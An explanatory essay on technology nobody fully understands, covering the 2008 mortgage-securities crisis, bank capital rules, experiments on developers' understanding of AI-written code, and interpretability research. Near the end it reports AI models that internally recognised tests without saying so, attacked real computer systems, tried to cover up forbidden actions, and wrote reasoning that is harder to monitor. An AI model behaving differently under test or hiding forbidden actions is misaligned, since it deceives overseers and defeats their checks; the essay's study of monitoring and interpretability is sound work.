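Andra Ghent, Walter Torous and Rossen Valkanov found in 2019 that securities from more complex mortgage deals defaulted more often, yet investors had not earned higher returns on them. They measured complexity by features such as the length of the prospectus and the number of tranches. They suspected that issuers had used complexity to hide poor quality, in which case it helped to sell loans that were already bad.

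Christopher Foote, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, economists at the US Federal Reserve, argued in 2012 that the main cause of the crisis was a shared belief that house prices would not fall far. Investors had detailed data on the mortgages, and analysts understood how falling house prices would affect them. In 2005 analysts at Lehman calculated that a typical pool of subprime loans would lose about 17% of its value if house prices fell by 5% a year for three years. They called this scenario "meltdown" and gave it a 5% chance. Many people inside the industry also lost heavily, which suggests they did not know how bad the securities were.

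Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig calculated in 2018 that AAA mortgage securities issued by private companies before the crisis had lost an average of 2.3% by the end of 2013. That was a poor result for securities that were supposed to be almost free of risk, but much milder than the collapse people remember. The subprime AAA securities did particularly well.

These findings can be reconciled because Ospina and Uhlig studied securities made directly from mortgages, not the CDOs built from those securities. In the simulation by Coval and colleagues, the senior tranches of the original pools were also robust, but the AAA tranches at the next level of securitization were fragile. Real CDOs behaved much like the simulated ones. Merrill Lynch underwrote 30 AAA tranches of such CDOs in 2007, and rating agencies later downgraded 27 of them to junk.

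The sociologist Donald MacKenzie offered an explanation for why the agencies missed this. He found that the specialists who evaluated mortgage securities were a different group from those who evaluated CDOs. The CDO specialists generally accepted the existing ratings of the mortgage securities inside each CDO, and treated those securities much like company bonds. Each group knew its own methods well, but few people considered what a fall in house prices would do to the mortgage securities and the CDOs at once.

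The rating agencies also had a conflict of interest, because they earned their fees from the companies whose securities they rated. Moody's got 44% of its revenue from structured products in 2006. An analyst at one agency complained in 2007 that its model missed half the risk of a deal, but that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

The Big Questions reports Gorton's view that the subprime market was too small to cause such a large crisis alone. Subprime loans began to fail in January 2007, months before the panic started. A shared mistake about house prices was probably the main cause of the original losses. CDOs then magnified some of those losses, and lenders withdrew from sound and unsound banks alike because they could not tell where the losses were. Simpler securities might well have prevented some of the panic, though not the fall in house prices.

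### Thicker rulebooks

After the crisis, regulators tried to make the connections between banks easier to follow. They required banks to send many derivatives trades through a clearing house, which stands between the buyer and the seller, so each bank needs to worry about the clearing house rather than every firm it trades with. Nautilus describes this "hub-and-spoke" arrangement as a major aim of the new rules.

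Haldane had used a simulation to show why this might help. It measured how widely the price of insurance against a company's default could vary, depending on how many trading partners the insurer had. Having 50 partners instead of two narrowed the range from 0.18 percentage points to 0.02 when people knew fairly well how the partners were connected, but widened it from 0.27 points to 0.87 when they knew little about the connections. With a single clearing house, the uncertainty vanished, provided that the clearing house could not fail.

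Regulators also required banks to have more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Two main ratios are used to measure whether a bank has enough. The leverage ratio divides capital by the total value of the bank's assets. The risk-weighted ratio does the same but counts safer assets at less than their full value.

Suppose a bank has $30 billion of capital and $1,000 billion of assets, so its leverage ratio is 3%. If $800 billion of the assets are AAA securities that count at 20% of their value, and the rest count in full, the weighted total is $360 billion and the risk-weighted ratio is 8.3%. The bank looks much stronger by this measure. But a loss of 2.3% on the AAA securities, the average that Ospina and Uhlig found, would use up about 60% of the bank's capital, and a loss of 4% would use up all of it.

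Haldane and Madouros (2012) argued in *The dog and the frisbee* that financial regulation had become far too complex. A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing physics by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant, and they thought regulators also needed simple rules. The first international agreement on bank capital, Basel I, had 30 pages in 1988. Basel II had 347 in 2004, and Basel III had 616 in 2010. In the United States, the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 had 37 pages, while the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 had 848. By July 2012, regulators had written another 8,843 pages of rules under Dodd-Frank, with only a third of the required rules finished.

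Page counts exaggerate the difference between Glass-Steagall and Dodd-Frank, since Dodd-Frank covers many more subjects. The number of estimates that rules require is a better measure of complexity. Basel II encouraged banks to calculate risk weights with their own models, and a large bank might have to estimate several million numbers, often from a few decades of data or less.

Haldane and Madouros tested whether this complexity was useful. They studied about 100 of the world's largest banks, 37 of which failed or needed government help in the crisis. Before the crisis, the risk-weighted ratios of these 37 were not significantly different from those of the banks that survived, but their leverage ratios averaged 1.2 percentage points lower, a highly significant difference.

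But the result reversed for about 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 failed. Among these, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, while the leverage ratio did not significantly predict it. Haldane and Madouros suggest that complex measures may work better for simple banks, whose risks are easier to estimate. They also point out that American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have encouraged some of them to buy riskier assets.

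They then compared a model that used five kinds of information about a bank with models that used only one. When they fitted the models to 100 randomly chosen banks and used them to predict failures among others, the complex model did worse than assuming that every bank had the same chance of failing. With 1,000 banks, it did better than that assumption but worse than a model that used only the bank's liquid assets, such as cash and government bonds. A complex model has more numbers to estimate, so in a small sample it is more likely to fit chance patterns that don't hold for other banks.

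This is good evidence against relying on complex models alone, but weaker evidence for replacing them with the leverage ratio. A measure that predicted failure when little depended on it may stop doing so once banks have a reason to manage it, as the small American banks may already have shown. Haldane and Madouros accept this danger and suggest giving both ratios equal weight. They estimated that preventing failure among the largest banks would have taken a leverage ratio of more than 7%, whereas Basel III included one of 3%, mainly as a backstop.

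### Private credit

The new rules applied mainly to banks, and a growing share of lending to companies has since moved to investment funds. These loans, known as private credit, rarely trade, so there are few public prices to show when something is wrong. In September 2025 two American companies that had borrowed heavily from banks and funds went bankrupt. Tricolor sold cars to subprime borrowers, and First Brands made car parts. Both were accused of pledging the same assets to more than one lender.

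The following month Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, told a House of Lords committee that it was still unclear whether these were isolated cases or an early warning. He added that lenders were again slicing loans into tranches, which alarmed anyone who remembered the years before 2008. His deputy Sarah Breeden listed opacity among the market's weaknesses, along with high borrowing, poor lending standards and close links to the rest of the financial system. In December 2025 the Bank began an exercise with banks and private investment firms to test how they would behave in a severe downturn and how their reactions would affect one another.

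## AI-written code and what developers understand of it (2021–2026)

A programmer who uses AI may not understand code they submitted under their own name an hour earlier, whereas investors who misunderstood CDOs had bought them from someone else.

GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as people type, appeared in 2021. Early research mostly measured how much time such tools saved. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) found that developers with Copilot wrote a simple web server 55.8% faster than developers without it. A developer interviewed for *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024) described giving errors to ChatGPT and letting it fix them. Newer tools, called coding agents, can edit and run whole programs with little supervision. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues,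 2026) cites a report from Anthropic that, by May 2026, its own agent was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software.

### Cognitive debt and intent debt

Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, taught a course in which student teams used AI to build software products. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes one team that was stuck by the eighth week because simple changes kept breaking other parts of its program. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey looked into the problem with them, nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

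Storey thinks that even before AI, teams had no one who understood everything and needed only enough shared understanding to change their software safely. Cognitive debt is a shortfall in that shared understanding. It resembles what Naur called the death of a program, except that it can happen while the whole team is still there. Storey considers the speed at which the gap can grow, and the difficulty of noticing it, to be new. People who write code themselves, even badly, form some idea of how it works, but those who accept an AI's code can skip that step, and the program may still run and pass its tests.

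Storey uses "intent debt" to mean goals, limits and reasons that nobody wrote down. If programmers at the insurer with the unexplained plan K7 could not work out how the code calculates a K7 payment, they would have cognitive debt. The missing reason for the exception is intent debt, which would remain even if every programmer could follow the calculation.

Other researchers use "cognitive debt" to describe an effect on an individual's thinking. In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna and her colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays, and found the weakest connectivity between brain regions in those who used ChatGPT. Storey uses the term for a debt that a team builds up, which can happen even when everyone is thinking hard. For example, each programmer may understand a different part of the code, and the only one who knows how two parts connect may resign.

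The student team's experience is only an anecdote, and teams in a hurry lost track of their own designs long before AI. Several experiments have since tested the narrower claim that people understand code less well when an AI writes it.

### Finding planted errors

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java tasks: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. Each participant did one task alone and another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The researchers then planted four errors in each of the participant's two solutions, and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants did not know beforehand that they would have to look for errors.

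| Code | Errors found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Participants searched code they had written themselves about 20% faster than AI-assisted code and found about 11% more errors in it. They still understood the AI-assisted code much better than code they had never seen, so asking for code and checking it evidently teaches people something. Those who relied most on the AI's code and copied most of the task description into their prompts did worst.

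The AI saved participants about ten minutes of programming and added 30 seconds to their search for errors. But they missed 20% of the errors in the AI-assisted code, compared with 11.5% in their own, and a missed error can waste far more than ten minutes.

Memory accounted for some of the difference. Participants said they recognised 59% of the errors they found in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. The advantage from memory would presumably fade within weeks. The difference between the two kinds of code was also only just statistically significant.

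Participants judged their own understanding fairly well. Higher ratings tended to go with finding errors faster, unlike in many of the experiments on zips and chatbots. Yet 18 of the 33 who gave ratings reported the same level of understanding for both solutions.

### Learning a library and building a game

Programmers often have to learn an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code, while they work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers use a library that was new to them, designed for programs that do several things at once. Half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding faults. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some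 of them spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understood a program they had just made. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of noughts and crosses with a five-by-five board. Some had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

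The agent group built the game faster and more accurately but did much worse on 12 questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. When they had to add features without the agent, they did only slightly better than the chatbot group, even though they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. Most still preferred the agent, although they realised they understood less.

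The questions tested several kinds of understanding. Agent users were worse at recognising what was in their code and at saying what a piece of it was for. They were not clearly worse at predicting the effect of changing a piece they were shown, which is close to the what-if test that de Jong and De Haro propose. So the loss was partly a loss of familiarity with the code, though a programmer who doesn't know what a program contains will struggle to find the piece to change.

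Two smaller experiments found less. Oertel and colleagues describe one by Alakmeh and colleagues, in which 21 people showed no major difference in understanding with or without AI. But participants who let the AI lead did well only while they had it, and struggled to explain their work or apply it to a new task. In the other, 15 people using Copilot to extend an existing program got more done but understood the program no better. With so few people, only a large difference was likely to show up.

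### From one method to a million lines

These tasks were small, and the longest took a couple of hours. In the experiment with planted errors, the errors were in single methods, which are short named pieces of code, and the chatbot was a small model that ran on the researchers' own equipment. A stronger AI might write clearer code, or it might give people less reason to read it. Nobody had to return to the code a year later or take over a colleague's part, so the experiments cannot show whether small gaps in understanding add up to Storey's cognitive debt.

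They also compare AI-written code with a programmer's own, whereas most of the code in a large system was written by somebody else. A programmer who inherits code may find a human colleague's as unfamiliar as an AI's. But the colleague once understood that code as well as Oertel's participants understood their own, while the person who knows a piece of AI-written code best may only have skimmed it before accepting it.

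### Landmines

Between February and May 2026, Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents, most of them at large technology companies, and later surveyed 80 more. One interviewee had submitted about 100,000 lines of code in six months without writing any of them. Another said a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. A third knew there was a "landmine" in the AI's code but felt unable to stop.

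Some teams no longer try to understand a fault. They ask the AI to find and fix the cause, then run their tests again. These teams can still repair their software as long as the AI is available, but they have given up the ability to explain it. This can work if the tests cover whatever the repair might break. Only 53.9% of the people surveyed thought this practice was effective, the lowest share for any of the 12 practices they rated.

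One interviewee suggested keeping only the specifications and tests, and having an AI rewrite the program whenever it needs to change. With AI, the fresh start that Naur favoured takes much less work. But the new program will have only the behaviour that somebody specified or tested. If nobody had specified or tested the exception for plan K7, it would disappear, and the insurer might not find out until a customer's lawyer got in touch.

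*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 articles, blog posts and similar sources published between February 2025 and September 2026. Their writers describe programs that worked but caused trouble when someone had to change or explain them. One writer claimed that a ten-minute fix becomes a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. The collection can't show how common such trouble is, because people who blog about AI are not typical programmers and the number of sources peaked the month after Storey published a widely read post on the subject.

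The same writers propose remedies, such as keeping each change small enough to review in one sitting, or not accepting code until somebody can explain it. One describes setting up an agent to quiz programmers about its code before they can save it to the project. A little evidence supports closer checking. In the experiment with the web game, students who approved the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by typing their next request. But each group had only six or seven students, and those who approved changes file by file had known more to begin with.

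### Twice as many changes

If developers understand much less of their code, more of it should go wrong. The best evidence that this has not happened so far comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling engineers' output within a year.

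They counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. Among the 564 developers with enough data for the main analysis, the monthly average rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. Developers who made an AI-written change were no more likely to follow it with a fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment that found other developers had no extra difficulty when they later extended code written with AI. A sudden collapse in quality would probably have shown up in these figures.

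A slow decline in understanding might not have shown up as more reversed changes. A team reverses a change only if someone notices a problem and traces it to that change, which gets harder as understanding declines. Programmers who do not know which change caused a fault may add a patch instead. The researchers had no records of service failures or of how hard the code was to maintain. Most of the AI-written code was also less than a year old. Output rose by about 44% in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The company was therefore gaining most in the code that had had the least time to become hard to change. OS/360 became harder to change only gradually, over many releases.

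The company's review process changed much more than its reversals. Normally, a colleague reads each change before it becomes part of the program, which catches mistakes and means a second person knows the code. The share of changes that any human colleague reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total number of changes had also more than tripled, roughly nine times as many now went without human review. The share of changes on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, and most of the additional human reviews were approvals without any comment.

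Public projects show a milder version of this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very prolific people accounted for it.

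### Asking the AI instead of a colleague

Perhaps none of this matters if an AI can explain any piece of code when somebody needs to understand it. An AI can read 20,000 lines in minutes, and it is still available after developers retire. A team might let its understanding lapse and use an AI to regain it later, much as people rely on plumbers.

People can learn from an AI's explanations. Shen and Tamkin sorted their AI users into six patterns of use. Average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86% in the three patterns that involved more thinking, such as asking only about concepts, and from 24% to 39% in the other three. People who had the AI write the code and then worked to understand it scored highest. In the web game experiment, however, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64%, about the same as the 25 who copied the instructions into their prompts. These groups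 are small. People also chose their own way of working, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions.

A team may not need to learn anything lasting if it can get the right answer when it needs one. As with old COBOL programs, an AI can usually find out what code does by reading and running it, but the reasons behind the code are harder to recover. One person Lyu and colleagues interviewed said he sometimes has to ask the developer who wrote a piece of code, and that "the model has no way to ask". A blogger quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues warned that an AI may invent a convincing reason, which is worse than admitting ignorance.

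A colleague who knows a program can also point out things that nobody thought to ask about, as the original compiler programmers did when Naur's second group overlooked features the compiler already had. Developers in *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* complained that AI answered the specific question and left out the wider context. Today's agents can read an entire project and criticise a plan, so they might well have spotted the features that the second group missed. They would have had more trouble finding out about a design that someone had tried and abandoned without leaving a record.

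None of these experiments compared an AI's explanation with one from the person who wrote the code. The person's explanation might not be better, since people forget why they did things and can make up convincing reasons. But someone who took part in a decision had the evidence at the time, while an AI that reads the code years later has only whatever evidence was kept.

Storey therefore advises teams to record their reasons for a decision when they make it, since the reasons may be impossible to recover later. AI could make this easier, because programmers have to tell an agent in words what they want. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, some described writing down tacit knowledge so that AI could use it, and their colleagues can read it too. If the insurer had added plan K7 with an agent and kept the instructions, a programmer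 40 years later might find the reason in them.

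## Whether AI differs in kind from earlier technology that nobody understood (2016–2026)

Somebody typed the insurer's unexplained rule for plan K7 into the program, presumably for a reason. Nobody typed the numbers that determine what a modern AI model does, so there is no forgotten reason to look for. People disagree about whether this makes AI a new kind of thing or only the latest technology that nobody fully understands.

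### Already too complex in 2016

Some writers thought technology had outgrown its makers' understanding well before chatbots became common. The complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman argued in *Overcomplicated* (2016) that even the engineers at Apple and Toyota do not perfectly understand the software in their own phones and cars. He thought such systems now behaved more like nature than like a mathematical model, so people should study their accidents and flukes for clues about how they work. According to RealClearBooks' *Technology is Too Complicated* (2016), he wanted ordinary users to explore the workings of their devices as well.

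One of the book's examples, according to its publisher, is the New York Stock Exchange's suspension of trading on 8 July 2015. But the next day the exchange blamed a software update, so the halt was a surprise that was soon explained. Investigators could also explain the Three Mile Island accident and the Ariane 5 failure afterwards.

The computer scientist Danny Hillis went further in an essay from the same year, Long Now's *The Enlightenment is Dead, Long Live the Entanglement*. He wrote that people had begun to treat their machines as they once treated nature, by bargaining with and coaxing them. Some of his examples were programs that nobody had designed. A computer can make many random variations of a program, keep the ones that work best, vary those, and repeat this many times. Walking machines that were evolved this way on an early supercomputer exploited a rounding error that the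 programmers had not known about. Hillis thought it might be hard to tell what a particular line of an evolved program was for, and that it was probably a mistake to assume the line had a specific purpose.

Hillis saw this as part of a long development, but expected that machines that learn would take it much further. HPPR's *Welcome to the Entanglement* (2016), a commentary on Arbesman's book, described a similar, long-held suspicion that people would not understand a real AI even if they built one, because it would be as messy and as shaped by history and culture as they are.

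### Grown more than built

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people's failure to understand their own AI systems is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

His argument depends on how engineers make these systems. A language model is a neural network, a program that contains billions of numbers called weights. Engineers write the training procedure and the formulas that combine the weights with a piece of text to predict the next word. The weights start out random. The procedure runs the model on some text, compares its prediction with the real next word, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions, the model predicts well. The engineers can explain every line of the training procedure, but they cannot tell from it what any particular weight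 is for.

Amodei wrote that a character in a video game speaks a line because a person programmed it, but when an AI summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it produced one word rather than another. He compared training an AI to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, but not the plant's exact shape.

The comparison is good, but it weakens the claim that AI is unprecedented. Farmers bred wheat for thousands of years without knowing about genes, and brewers used yeast long before anyone knew it was alive. Amodei's footnote lists other things that people understand in principle but not in detail, such as economies and snowflakes. People also relied on anaesthetics and on methods of processing bitter manioc without knowing why they worked.

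Bayer's chemists knew that aspirin was a molecule of 21 atoms, but they couldn't explain its effect on the human body, which nobody had designed. AI differs from medicines in an important way, because people made the thing they can't explain. But AI researchers can also read every weight, change any of them and repeat an experiment exactly, which doctors can't do with a patient.

Amodei's claim therefore holds for machines and software, because somebody could once explain each part of a nuclear plant, a rocket or a COBOL program, even if nobody could explain the whole. The claim does not hold for technology in the broader sense that includes crops, crafts and medicines.

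### Debts that feed one another

Jonathan Zittrain accepts that AI has precedents. His idea of intellectual debt, the use of answers that nobody can yet explain, came from thinking about medicines. According to the leaflet for modafinil, for example, nobody knows how the drug keeps people awake. Zittrain worries that machine learning spreads such answers from medicine to almost every field.

He also expects the debts to compound as one system's output becomes another's input. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed an ordinary used book about flies on sale at Amazon for $1.7 million. Each day, one seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times a rival's, and the rival's software set its price at 1.27059 times the first seller's. Each round multiplied the price by about 1.268. At that rate, a $40 book reaches $1.7 million in about 45 days.

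Anyone could have understood either rule alone. The cause was an unforeseen interaction between them, as in many earlier accidents. If the systems had been neural networks, Eisen could not have worked out the cause with a little arithmetic. Zittrain suggests that society keep a record of where it relies on unexplained answers, so that researchers know which ones most need an explanation. That seems sensible, though companies that can't list the software components they use would also struggle to list the unexplained answers they rely on.

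### AI beside the earlier cases

The table compares a large AI model with three earlier technologies.

| | Bitter manioc | General anaesthetics | Old COBOL system | Large AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a specialist explain each part? | Yes, but only since chemists found the cyanide | Partly | Usually, apart from missing reasons | Partly |
| Did people build it to a specification? | No | No | Yes, though they may have lost it | Only the training procedure |
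| Can people study its parts separately? | Yes | Partly | It depends on the code | Researchers disagree |
| Is testing enough without an explanation? | While conditions stay the same | Yes, with close monitoring | Until someone has to change it | For familiar uses |
| Do people who could repair it remain? | Yes | Doctors can change the dose or the drug | Fewer each year | Yes, mostly by training it again |

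Specialists' ability to explain the parts of an AI model is changing quickly. The obvious parts to study are its neurons, small units that each combine many inputs into one number. Researchers had mostly given up on explaining neurons individually. One well-known neuron reacted to pictures of both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading theory was superposition, the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by mixing unrelated ones together.

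Researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the mixture. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million concepts, or "features", in one of its models this way, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion. Researchers could also trace some simple chains of reasoning. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a feature for Dallas, then one for Texas, then one for Austin.

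In November 2026, researchers at Goodfire argued that this detour had been largely unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open model have a single main job, counting strong positive and strong negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata presents the idea as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. An earlier project, which Cammarata had started at OpenAI in 2023, could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even on its most generous measure.

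In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested part of this on another open model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on a few neurons at a time. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Given only the description, another AI predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, though using random text for comparison made the task easier.

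If these results hold up, neural networks are closer to Simon and Ando's nearly decomposable systems than most researchers had thought, and a specialist could usefully study one part at a time. But testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished designs. Even a description of every neuron would leave a lot to explain. Naur's second group of programmers had the compiler's full annotated code and still missed how its design worked.

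### When testing is enough

Anaesthetists rely on testing because patients' bodies are broadly alike and someone monitors them throughout. AI models face far more varied conditions. Zittrain describes how students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology imperceptibly changed a photograph of a cat, and Google's image software classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. They also made a plastic turtle that the software classified as a rifle from every angle. Ordinary tests would not have revealed either mistake, because nobody comes across such images by chance.

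Tests are also less reliable if a model behaves differently during them. This problem has a precedent in Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during testing. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model can pick up a similar tendency in training without anyone intending it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to put a model's internal activity into words. One copy of the model turns a snapshot of the original's activity into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry much of the information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers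 used the method to find cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test, although its answers did not mention this. The training does not require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

Such tools are part of the reason Anthropic has changed its interpretability priorities. Amodei had wanted interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, to detect most problems reliably by 2027. His company's interpretability team had long aimed to understand completely how neural networks work. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now puts more weight on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

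One reason was that people can learn less from the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Anthropic also needed to investigate incidents in which its models had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey wrote that tools that turn a model's internal activity into text already support Anthropic's monitoring, but are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

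Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Others still want a full explanation of how networks work. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers keep finding simpler and more accurate accounts of parts of a network, and that these accounts make it much easier to tell what the network is doing.

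Anthropic's announcement came within weeks of Goodfire's encouraging results. The two can be consistent, because a better explanation does not always make a better tool. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that individual neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than software trained for that purpose. And anaesthetists got better at monitoring patients long before anyone could explain how the drugs cause unconsciousness.

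### Who will learn to repair things

AI companies currently have plenty of people who can repair their models, usually by training a model further without finding the particular weights at fault. Two economic models address the broader question of whether people will keep acquiring expertise once AI can give them the answers.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who studies a difficult case learns about the patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know. The doctor gets hardly any of the benefit from adding to general knowledge, so has no personal reason to care about it. If AI gives good advice about each patient, doctors study less, and general knowledge grows more slowly.

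General knowledge also goes out of date. If *X* is the present stock and *E* is what people add to it, the next period's stock, *X*′, is given by

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *E*) + *D*,

where *D* reflects how fast the world changes. Suppose *D* is 0.25 and *X* and *E* are both 2. Then 1/*X*′ is 0.5, so the stock stays at 2. If AI leads people to add only 1, the stock falls to about 1.7 in the next period and eventually to about 1.6. But people also get less out of studying a case when they have less general knowledge to apply to it, so they study even less and the stock falls further.

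How far general knowledge falls depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how strongly people respond to incentives. If it is below 4, general knowledge shrinks but settles at a positive level. If it is above 4, sufficiently accurate AI makes general knowledge disappear, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% drop in the reward for studying would cut the time people spend on it by about a third. Economists usually find a much weaker response when they study pay and working hours, so a partial decline seems more likely than a collapse, though people may cut back on learning more easily than on work.

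Even without a collapse, people in the model become worse off once AI is accurate enough. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that deliberately making AI's advice less precise could help. That would be hard to defend to a patient. In their model, better sharing of what people learn always helps. They mention evidence that programmers ask and answer fewer questions on the public website Stack Overflow now that they can ask an AI.

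The result assumes that advice about a case is useless without general knowledge, and that AI doesn't produce much general knowledge itself. The second assumption looks doubtful in mathematics, where AI has solved many open problems. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add knowledge of its own, general knowledge no longer fell to zero, but their other conclusions held as long as AI could not fully replace human effort.

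In that model, people can still learn but have less reason to. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) considers juniors who want to learn but lose the chance. Junior staff do routine work for low pay and pick up tacit knowledge from experts. If a machine does the routine work more cheaply, experts hire fewer juniors, and the next generation of experts is less skilled. The economy automates too much because juniors can't afford to pay for training and today's experts don't bear the losses to future generations.

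Ide estimates the effect on growth. With his main assumptions, the long-run annual growth rate falls by

102 × [1 − (1 − *ax*²)^(1/40)]

percentage points, where *a* is the share of junior tasks that AI takes over and *x* is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge. Ide sets *x* at 0.65. If AI takes over 5% of junior tasks, growth falls by about 0.05 points a year. If it takes over 30%, growth falls by about 0.35 points, and a one-off gain of 7% from using AI disappears within 20 years. By 2100 output would be about 14% lower than without AI.

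These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and they are very sensitive to *x*. If *x* were half as large, the second loss would be only about 0.08 points. Ide also leaves out any new ideas that AI itself contributes, and assumes that all the automated tasks would have taught juniors something. Some evidence suggests that the process has begun. Ide cites a study in which employment among young workers fell by about 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, while older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs.

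AI could also make up for some of the loss by giving poorly trained experts access to the skill they lack. Ide finds that this helps but also gives juniors less reason to learn by doing. The team could then work only while the AI is there, like a team with cognitive debt. Nuclear weapons designers faced a similar danger when the United States stopped testing bombs.

### Checking without reading

AI may also make some technology easier to understand. It can describe what old COBOL programs do, and Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to study neurons that people could never have examined one by one. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, language models are making it feasible to formally verify much more software, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification.

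Mathematics offers an extreme example of what such checking can do. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, far more than anyone could check by reading, but it was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that computer checks also confirmed a version with 76,000 lines, short enough that someone might read it.

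Mathematicians could trust the result without reading the proof because the hypothesis is short and exact. They only had to confirm that the computer had checked the right statement. Aircraft control software can sometimes be specified just as exactly. But nobody has written an exact specification of a good answer to a question about a rash or a tax return.
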